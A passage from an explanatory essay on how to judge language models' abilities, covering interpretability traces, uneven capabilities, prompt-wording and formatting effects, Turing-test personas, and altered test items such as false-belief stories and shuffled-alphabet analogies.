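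A more recent paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describes a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B, which it calls an "addition module". To work out which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It uses the same module for days of the week and for ordinary sums. The model represents each number as positions on several circles, each of which records the remainder after dividing by a different number. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10 and position 17 on the circle for 100. The module adds the positions on each circle separately. Goodfire think that the large circle is imprecise and that the small ones tell neighbouring numbers apart, which is much like Claude's split between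 rough size and last digit.

Researchers disagree about what to call such machinery. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that together produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and proposed an algorithm that works on numbers arranged along a helix. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists several competing accounts. Part of the disagreement may be about words. "The sum ends in 5" is a narrow rule, but a complete set of such rules, combined correctly, can add any two numbers in its range. It is reasonable to call that set a procedure.

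### What tracing cannot show

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those traces captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because they published the successes, their examples show that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses it or whether a larger model has it. Each trace also covers a single step of text generation, and a 2026 agent may take thousands of such steps to finish a task.

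The substitute can also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Researchers at Anthropic give a simple example on their Transformer Circuits Thread, using a model that computes the absolute value of a number. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used. In a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew, the substitute turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts but still predicted the model's behaviour correctly. The LessWrong post about this work also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models.

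Tracing of this kind could invent or exaggerate a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the evidence for the shortcut is weaker than the evidence for the Texas step, which also rests on changes made to the original model. Swapping features can mislead too. Goodfire had to enlarge its circles to many times their natural size to change Llama's answers, and it calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". In tracing's favour, Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research, reports that several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method and reproduced many of its findings.

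No trace can tell us whether the process deserves the name "reasoning", either, because that depends partly on what people mean by the word.

### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

Large models are trained on too much data for anyone to say exactly where a given strength or weakness came from. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, the science writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch. It learned to solve the 15 puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

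Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle. A "sentence" starts with 16 tokens that describe the scrambled board and continues with the tiles to move, in order. He generated a million random boards and solved them with a conventional algorithm. He then trained a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, on this data alone to predict the next token in the solutions.

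The model played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two more by another route and failed on the other two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It assigned probabilities above 97% to its first wrong moves, so these errors did not show up as low confidence.

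The model learned a method that worked on trillions of boards but failed on the few that a child would find easiest, because its training boards were random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million had roughly a 28% chance of containing even one. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but such boards appeared only after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never as starting boards.

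Someone who tested this model on random boards would conclude that it had mastered the puzzle, while someone who started with an easy board, as most people would with a learner, would conclude that it couldn't play. Both would be wrong about the boards they hadn't tried. The model is only an illustration, since commercial models learn from far more varied data and get further training. But it shows that imitation alone can produce a general method that still fails on easy boards.

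### Why skill is uneven across tasks

The word "jagged" became associated with AI in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in the title of a paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "jagged intelligence" the following year. The pattern has several compatible explanations.

One reason a model's abilities are uneven is that developers can train hardest where a computer can check the answer, as it often can for proofs and code. No program can reliably check whether a model gave tactful advice or noticed that a request made no sense. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes mathematics and programming ahead of abilities people use every day.

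Gaps in the training data are another. Bhatia's easy boards are an extreme case, and long multiplication is a more ordinary one. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that a model has to keep track of partial products while it works, and that it is less likely to have seen a problem in training the more complex the problem is. A model that hasn't learned a process for multiplying has little else to use on problems it hasn't seen.

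Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that some of the gaps share a source. Text records what people concluded, but seldom how they noticed a mistake, dropped a failing plan or judged what someone else was thinking. They call these hidden functions "cognitive dark matter", after the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Their list includes monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life, forming new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

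The researchers asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess puzzles that a player could win in one move. None did so reliably. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the chess positions were often illegal or had no winning move. When the researchers gave feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept the same approach, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

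Mineault and colleagues also classified 37 benchmarks that developers reported when they released leading models in late 2025, and found that few tested these hidden functions. This supports their claim that developers neglect to measure them, but it is weaker evidence that the neglect causes the failures.

Their other argument uses METR's time horizons. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. Since GPT-4, the ratio for models has stayed near 0.2, even as the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04. Mineault and colleagues infer that people are much better than models at catching their own errors and recovering, which helps them most on long tasks. But a low ratio can also result from failing many short tasks, which isn't evidence of good self-monitoring.

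As a remedy, they propose training models on records of how people think as well as what they produce: eye movements, spoken commentary, brain recordings, and the hidden quantities that psychologists use models to infer from behaviour. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. They acknowledge that whether this would work is an open question.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more pessimistic in The Yale Review. Mitchell thinks the unevenness arguably comes from the intrinsic limits of systems trained to mimic human language. People explore the world, act on it and care about the results, while a language model passively predicts the next token. Mitchell argues that these systems' bizarre errors show that whatever models of the world they have are not like ours. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who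 believes that predicting text teaches a network about the world but says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018, researchers reported that an image classifier was accurate on skin lesions partly because photographs of malignant ones were more likely to include a ruler. The same can happen with a language model, on any test where a shortcut and the intended method give the same answer.

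The main reply is that new models keep succeeding where earlier ones failed. Mineault and colleagues expected that a new release might fix their chess example before anyone read about it. They also said that models struggled with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out unfamiliar rules. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, who introduced the test. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. "Passive prediction" also describes models less accurately than it used to, now that developers reward them for solving problems and let them act through tools.

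These gains are evidence against any particular failure being permanent. They don't show that skill is becoming more even across tasks, because a developer can fix one weakness without affecting others. Adding easy boards to Bhatia's training set would probably fix his model's strangest failure, but it wouldn't reveal other failures that nobody had looked for. Improvement across several tasks at once is stronger evidence for the optimists. o1-preview did better than earlier models on rare versions of several tasks, including forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, where McCoy and colleagues measured 99.9% accuracy. But the same training didn't remove its bias toward probable answers.

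The gaps that have closed are also a biased sample. Developers fix the failures that people find and publicise, so the well-known ones disappear first, and how fast they disappear is weak evidence of how many remain.

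## How the wording of a prompt can reverse the verdict

Changing the prompt alone made GPT-4 much better at shift ciphers. Because the prompt can change a model's probability of success, two people using different prompts can repeat a test as often as they like and still disagree about the model. An early dispute of this kind began with some absurd questions.

### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2020 Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It did well on simple facts, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, but it answered absurd questions just as readily. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one, and when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two.

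Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt for GPT-3's failure to reject nonsense questions. GPT-3 had not been trained as a conversational assistant and simply continued a transcript. Cammarata argued that it supplied whatever the AI in the transcript would say, right or wrong. He added a preamble describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began to give that reply.

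Cammarata admitted that he might have been lucky, so a blogger tried the idea on more questions and described the results in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 still rejected "How many bonks are in a quoit?", but not by a wide margin. The first token of the rejection, "yo be real", had a probability of 36%. The next most likely token had 17.5% and led to the answer "A quoit has two bonks."

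For the main test, the blogger set the temperature to zero and gave GPT-3 the preamble, eight sensible questions with answers, and five nonsense questions, each answered "yo be real". GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 new nonsense questions. It missed only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people also ask seriously. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were questions it had no way to answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

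At first GPT-3 also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" The blogger noticed that both examples in the prompt that started with "How" were nonsense questions. After the blogger added two sensible ones, about how to change a tyre and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the question correctly. The tally of 29 includes this as a success.

The blogger also rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions, which the tally leaves out, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight. With "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" in the prompt as an example of nonsense, it also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" GPT-3 had apparently learned to recognize nonsense in general, but also to reject anything that resembled the examples.

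A count of rejected nonsense questions can't reveal this, because a program that always replied "yo be real" would reject all of them. A better measure is selectivity, which is how much more often a model gives an answer when that answer is correct than when it isn't. GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones, a difference of 74 percentage points. Replacing the 36 sensible questions with the eight rewrites reduces the difference to 18 points. Both figures come from small samples.

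### Hofstadter's questions and Davis's controls

The same argument broke out again two years later. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender (not the Bender of the parrot paper) had been inventing questions for GPT-3, and Hofstadter published some of the exchanges in The Economist in June 2022. Terrence Sejnowski (2022) reprinted the article in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date.

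Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought its fluent prose had no concepts behind it, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that GPT-3 babbled when that text held nothing relevant. He believed most people never noticed because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in print.

A LessWrong user called rictic replied with a preamble much like Cammarata's. With it, GPT-3 could often tell Hofstadter's kind of question from a sensible one. But a commenter raised a good objection, that warning GPT-3 about nonsense makes it much easier to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that only one question in a thousand is nonsense. To be 90% sure that a question is nonsense, you need evidence about 9,000 times as likely to turn up in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a preamble leads you to expect one in four,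 evidence 27 times as likely is enough. GPT-3 might be able to pass this easier test by noticing an odd pairing of words, such as "Egypt" with "transported", without understanding why Egypt can't move.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He tested this with odd but meaningful questions. He also thought rictic's preamble was ambiguous, because people might say "yo be real" to a question nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt therefore offered three options: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

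GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied that it didn't know whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, or whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. When it answered, it got five questions right and two wrong. It correctly predicted a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but also predicted one the day before. Davis published every question he tried with this prompt and concluded that GPT-3 distinguished the three categories better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

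His explanation also fits some of the blogger's results. GPT-3 had rejected "How many eyes does a foot have?" and accepted the same question about a spider, which is much more common. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also accepted the unfamiliar question "Can a bulldozer fit inside a breadbox?" as sensible and answered yes.

Hofstadter was right that GPT-3 did not object to nonsense unprompted, but it had some of the information it needed to do so, as his critics argued. His transcripts could not support his claim that there were no concepts behind the answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without a preamble in the prompt.

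### What a success or a failure can show

The blogger concluded from the episode that a good answer can prove that GPT-3 has an ability, but a bad one can't prove that the ability is missing. The point about bad answers is right for a single prompt but too strong for a long search. Suppose a model has an ability, and each prompt an experienced person tries has a 30% chance of bringing it out. If the attempts are independent, ten in a row will fail only about 3% of the time. Real attempts tend to resemble one another, so ten failures are weaker evidence than that. Still, long searches can be informative. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, settings and tools that bring out a model's best performance. If people who want the model to succeed have worked hard at elicitation and still failed, that is decent evidence that the ability is missing, though not proof, because nobody can try every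 prompt.

Success needs more scrutiny than the blogger's lesson suggests, because a prompt can contain the answer. Someone might add to the car-wash question, for example, that the car has to be there too. The "yo be real" preamble was a milder case. It included the right reply and a statement that some questions would call for it, but GPT-3 still had to identify which ones.

A new prompt can also fix one kind of error while introducing another. The preamble stopped GPT-3 from answering nonsense questions, but it also led GPT-3 to refuse to explain a hard drive. Someone who tested the preamble only on nonsense questions would have missed the new error.

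When people try many prompts and report the best one, its score may also be due to luck. A model that chose at random between answering and saying "yo be real" would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five questions right. If someone tried 20 prompts and the model's guesses were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one prompt produced a perfect score. Testing the winning prompt on new questions, including some for which "yo be real" would be the wrong reply, guards against all three problems.

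### Whether a model mirrors its interviewer

Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, offered a different explanation for the conflicting verdicts. He compared Hofstadter's interview with two others. In one, Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA about a girl who gives a boy a dandelion, which he crushes in his fist. LaMDA suggested that she might feel slighted, and Agüera y Arcas took the conversation as a sign that it could model what people think about one another. In the other, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. "Absolutely," LaMDA replied, and it called itself a person. Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and Google suspended him and later fired him.

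Sejnowski hypothesizes that a language model's apparent intelligence may reflect the intelligence of the person prompting it. He suggests that clever people with clever prompts get clever responses, and that people with strong views find those views deepened. He called this a "reverse Turing test" because the conversation reveals more about the person than about the machine. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) quotes him as saying that when he talks to ChatGPT, it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back.

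His main evidence came from asking GPT-3 Hofstadter's questions again. When the prompt described only a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 again gave a record for walking across the Channel, this time 10 hours and 33 minutes. When he added that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense, GPT-3 gave that reply to the questions about the Channel and the Golden Gate Bridge and still named the host city of the 1992 Olympics.

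Sejnowski then asked for explanations, using a preamble that also covered questions with "no clear answer". GPT-3 classed "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense, with the explanation that ants come in many sizes. Sejnowski thought people would call such a response reasoned if it came from a human. The response also looks like the blogger's problem with hard drives, since a person would probably have said a few millimetres.

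These exchanges are good evidence that the prompt matters, but they don't show that the model reflects the interviewer's intelligence. Lemoine's leading question fits that hypothesis well, but Hofstadter's interview fits it badly, because he is a distinguished thinker who knew his questions were absurd and he got foolish answers. Sejnowski suggests that a human who answered that way might have been playing along with the nonsense. That may be true of GPT-3 too, but if a model can mirror someone's intelligence, beliefs or tone, whichever fits, hardly any interview could count against the hypothesis. The three interviews also differed in topic and involved two different models.

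Sejnowski proposed a proper test of his hypothesis, in which human raters would score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model in each conversation. If the hypothesis is right, the two scores should be highly correlated. A low correlation would count against it, but it could still be wrong if the correlation were high, because good interviewers ask questions that leave room for a good answer, and raters who admire a question may score the reply generously.

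A stricter version would have interviewers of varying skill talk to one model and end with the same questions. Graders would see only the answers to those questions. If the grades didn't depend on who had interviewed the model, then that model would not be mirroring its interviewers, at least on those questions.

### How far formatting and word order can move a score

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt the same and varied only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing, and whether a colon or a line break followed "Answer". On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. GPT-3.5's largest gap was 56 points, but its median gap across 53 tasks was 6.4.

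The best prompt layout for one model was often not the best for another, which makes comparisons between models risky. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout. Both models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Word order can matter as well. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. They put the question either before or after the list, and ran each version 500 times at each length:

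| Items in the list | Correct with the question first | Correct with the list first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

A person would probably prefer to hear the question first, to know what to count. Ball and colleagues warn that intuitions about people are a poor guide to which changes won't affect a model's score.

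The "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" is an old mistake in psychology. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people spell nouns better than verbs, and tests many people on one list of each. Another researcher using different lists could get the opposite result, and both results could be statistically significant. Each researcher has learned something about particular words and wrongly extended it to all nouns and verbs. Evaluators of language models can make the same mistake when they test a model with one wording of a prompt and extend the result to other wordings.

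The usual error bar doesn't protect against it. For a measured accuracy q over N runs, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / N)

The margin of error for GPT-4's 61.2% on lists of 15 items is about 4.3 points either way, but moving the question to the end of the prompt raised the score by 27 points. The margin covers only chance differences between the randomly generated lists, because all 500 runs used the same wording. An evaluator who averaged over many prompts could make a broader claim. The scores are out of date, since GPT-4 had to answer directly and a current model would normally work through the list or run a line of code, but the statistical point still holds.

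### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers mark answers. On multiple-choice tests, many researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and count the most probable one as its answer, without reading what the model writes. In other tests, a program searches the reply for an exact phrase and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Either way, a new prompt can change the score without changing whether the model can answer the question.

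Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a small Google model, scored from 25% to 90% with the probability method, depending on the template. The researchers then had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. With this method, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores, a measure of how much they varied, fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The ranking of the models also became much more stable.

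Sclar and colleagues also mostly scored models by option probabilities, so part of the spread in their results may have the same cause. The mango example is harder to explain this way, because a wrong count is wrong under any scoring method. The model acting as judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt, which *JudgeSense* (2026) examines. But on ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got almost the same scores with a different judge, and human markers largely agreed with the judge's decisions.

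Average scores hide how often individual answers change with the template. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions were right with every template or wrong with every template, and the other 27% depended on the template. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions changed, but the total score hardly moved because some went from right to wrong while others went the other way. Someone who reads a benchmark table will therefore see a stable score, while someone who types in one question may find that a small change in wording changes whether the model gets it right.

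*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, tested eight fairly small open models on benchmark problems, each reworded about 20 times on average. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

The last figure is less dramatic than it looks because, like pass^k, it requires every attempt to succeed, though the attempts here are different wordings rather than repeated runs. A model with a 95% chance of success on each of 21 wordings would get all of them right only 34% of the time if its errors were independent. Some of the rewrites also changed more than style, since the permitted changes included removing content and adding ambiguity. Another language model checked that each rewrite still had the same answer, but Thakur and colleagues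 did not measure how well its checks agreed with human judgement.

They also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models can gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most seven percentage points but can lose up to 93.

### How sensitive newer models are

Wording seems to affect the strongest recent models much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second described an instructor with a perfect score and laid out a method for eliminating wrong answers, and the third allowed only a single letter as the response. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

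Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to improve them. But the two small models in the study, which got only about 57% and 63% right with the plain prompt, showed no significant effect of the prompt either. Their results were too noisy to rule out a modest one. The expert persona's failure to help is also some evidence against a strong form of the mirror hypothesis, at least for questions with one right answer. This evidence is indirect, because the models were given a line about an instructor rather than a conversation with one.

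Other recent work has found similar results for questions of judgement. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) found that DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable responses, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. They attribute the difference more to training and reasoning design than to size. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living creature or an object produced no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices, but cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect.

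For a strong 2026 model and a clearly stated question, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning will probably move the overall score by no more than a point or two. There is less evidence about long or ambiguous tasks. These studies tried to keep the task the same, and a prompt that changes the task can still have a very large effect.

### The persona effect in the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026) measured such an effect in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would pick the AI as the person half the time.

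Some versions of the models got only a basic prompt. It explained that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and it included background such as recent news. Other versions also got a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. These are the results of 1,023 games with students and paid online participants:

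| AI system | Chosen as the human, basic prompt | Chosen as the human, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | not applicable |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, interrogators took it for the human far more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either the students or the online participants. Two people could therefore honestly give opposite answers about whether GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test. In a later round with 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time. Jones and Bergen did not run that round without the persona, so the size of its effect on GPT-5 is unknown.

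Jones and Bergen picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. A prompt chosen this way can win by luck, but this one held up when they tested it in new games with two groups of people. The prompt gave the models a strategy but could not have given them the answers, since nobody knew what the interrogators would ask. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the models could not easily work out on their own what behaviour would seem human, even when told that this was the goal.

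Jones and Bergen still think that the models passed the Turing test, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. That seems right about what GPT-4.5 can do when told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but it would be wrong about what GPT-4.5 does when simply asked to seem human. The human players were given no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if they had been given the same one.

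## Changed test items: ability or remembered answers

Researchers can change the task rather than reword the prompt. They take a question that a model answers correctly, alter a detail, and check whether the model still gets it right. Changing some details, such as the child's name in a word problem, shouldn't affect the answer. When a change does alter the correct answer, a model that relies on memory may still give the old one.

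These tests are mainly meant to detect contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the model's training data. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Memorisation could explain this gap, but the later problems could also have been harder, so a fair comparison needs old and new questions of equal difficulty.

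One team tried to build such a set for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,000 problems that match GSM8K in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), while the most capable models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, as you would expect if they had memorised some of it.

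Even so, the gap could have other causes. The new problems may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorizing the answers. *Excess Separability* proposes using the model Pythia as a control, because its training text dates from before GSM8K circulated widely. If Pythia also does worse on the new problems, they are probably harder.

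The other important control is to test people on the same original and altered items. If their scores fall too, the alteration has made the questions harder or less clear, and the model's fall is weak evidence of memorisation. If only the model's score falls, memorisation is one possible explanation. Another is an auxiliary demand that people meet easily and the model doesn't. People and models also have to be tested under comparable conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question.

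### False-belief stories

The story about Alice's glasses that Agüera y Arcas typed into LaMDA is a false-belief test. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children understand that someone can believe something untrue.

In early 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski tried similar stories on OpenAI's models. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. The newest version of GPT-3 correctly predicted that the bag contained popcorn and that Sam believed it contained chocolate. It solved about nine in ten of the tasks, a result Kosinski compared to the level of a nine-year-old. The stories were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised their exact text, but their plot is a standard one in psychology.

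Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded within weeks by altering the stories. In one version the bag was transparent. In others Sam could not read, or a trusted friend had told Sam about the popcorn. Sam no longer had reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3 still predicted that Sam would. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

The alterations are informative because GPT-3's wrong answer was the right answer to the familiar version. We would expect this from a model that had learned the plot and made too little use of what Sam could see or know. But Ullman tried only a handful of alterations on one model, so we can't tell from them how often it would have made the mistake.

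The final version of Kosinski's paper, published in 2024, used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight stories: one with a false belief, three controls in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so one that always repeated the label would fail. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, while the GPT-3 version from the original claim passed only 20%. The criterion is demanding, since a model that got each story right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the tasks.

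In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared three language models with 1,907 people on several tests of social reasoning. GPT-4 did as well as people on the standard false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but people failed on half of the alterations too. The models' errors on that half are poor evidence of memorisation. The alterations that only the models failed on are still a problem for Kosinski's original claim.

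Another of their tests used stories about faux pas. In one, Lisa visits Jill, who has new curtains, and calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 often answered that the story did not give enough information, which counted as a failure. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered almost perfectly, so it could make the inference even though it often hadn't committed to an answer before.

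LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, had beaten people on the original question. Strachan and colleagues then changed the stories so that some no longer implied that the speaker was ignorant. LLaMA-2's advantage turned out to be illusory, and probably came from a tendency to answer "didn't know" whatever the story implied. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

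Other researchers have since asked whether models can identify a person's belief and also use it to predict what the person will do. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models a story about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps with mould inside. Leading models usually recognised that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but were much worse at predicting whether the shopper would pay for the can or report it. All these models are now out of date, so their scores don't show how models in 2026 would do.

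### Analogies in an invented alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter invented a test of analogy that uses strings of letters. In one problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems at least as well as college students, without any training on the task.

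Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that this success depended on the familiar alphabet. They gave people and models an alphabet in a new order and asked them to solve the same kinds of problems with it. Here is an item of this type, with only two letters swapped:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Alphabet with e and m swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Order | a b c d e f g h i j k l m n … | a b c d m f g h i j k l e n … |
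| Example | a b c d becomes a b c e | a b c d becomes a b c m |
| Question | i j k l becomes ? | i j k l becomes ? |
| Answer | i j k m | i j k e |

The rule is still "move the last letter one place", but a model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled up to 20 letters, and in some problems replaced the letters with symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on the altered problems, but people continued to do well, so the changes had not simply made the problems hard for everyone.

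Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new alphabets had added an auxiliary demand. To solve the problems, a model has to work out where letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting positions. The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which could find that l is in position 12 and e is in position 13. GPT-4 then solved the problems about as well as people did.

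This is a good reply, because the code only looks up positions in the alphabet. GPT-4 still had to work out that the last letter moves one place. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet, so the models had some ability to use one. Naming one letter is easier than keeping track of several while solving a problem, which may be why the check did not predict the scores. Code also makes the task more familiar. Once a program has replaced the letters with their positions, the shuffled problem becomes "1 2 3 4 changes to 1 2 3 5", the same as in the ordinary alphabet.

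GPT-4 could therefore solve these analogies with code but not reliably without it, while people did not need code. Whether GPT-4 had "the ability" depends on whether a fair test would allow code.

The dispute continues. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites the altered problems as evidence that the models were not robust to changes that left people's performance unaffected. The passage does not mention the reply about code. Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) tested children, adults and language models on letter-string problems. The children and adults could transfer what they knew to Greek letters and to a list of symbols, but the models could not. The children's success makes it harder to argue that the altered task requires unusual skill, but it doesn't show how the models would do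 with tools.

### School mathematics with new numbers

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns GSM8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its questions into templates to make a test called *GSM-Symbolic*. They filled each template with 50 sets of new names and numbers, producing 5,000 questions that required the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

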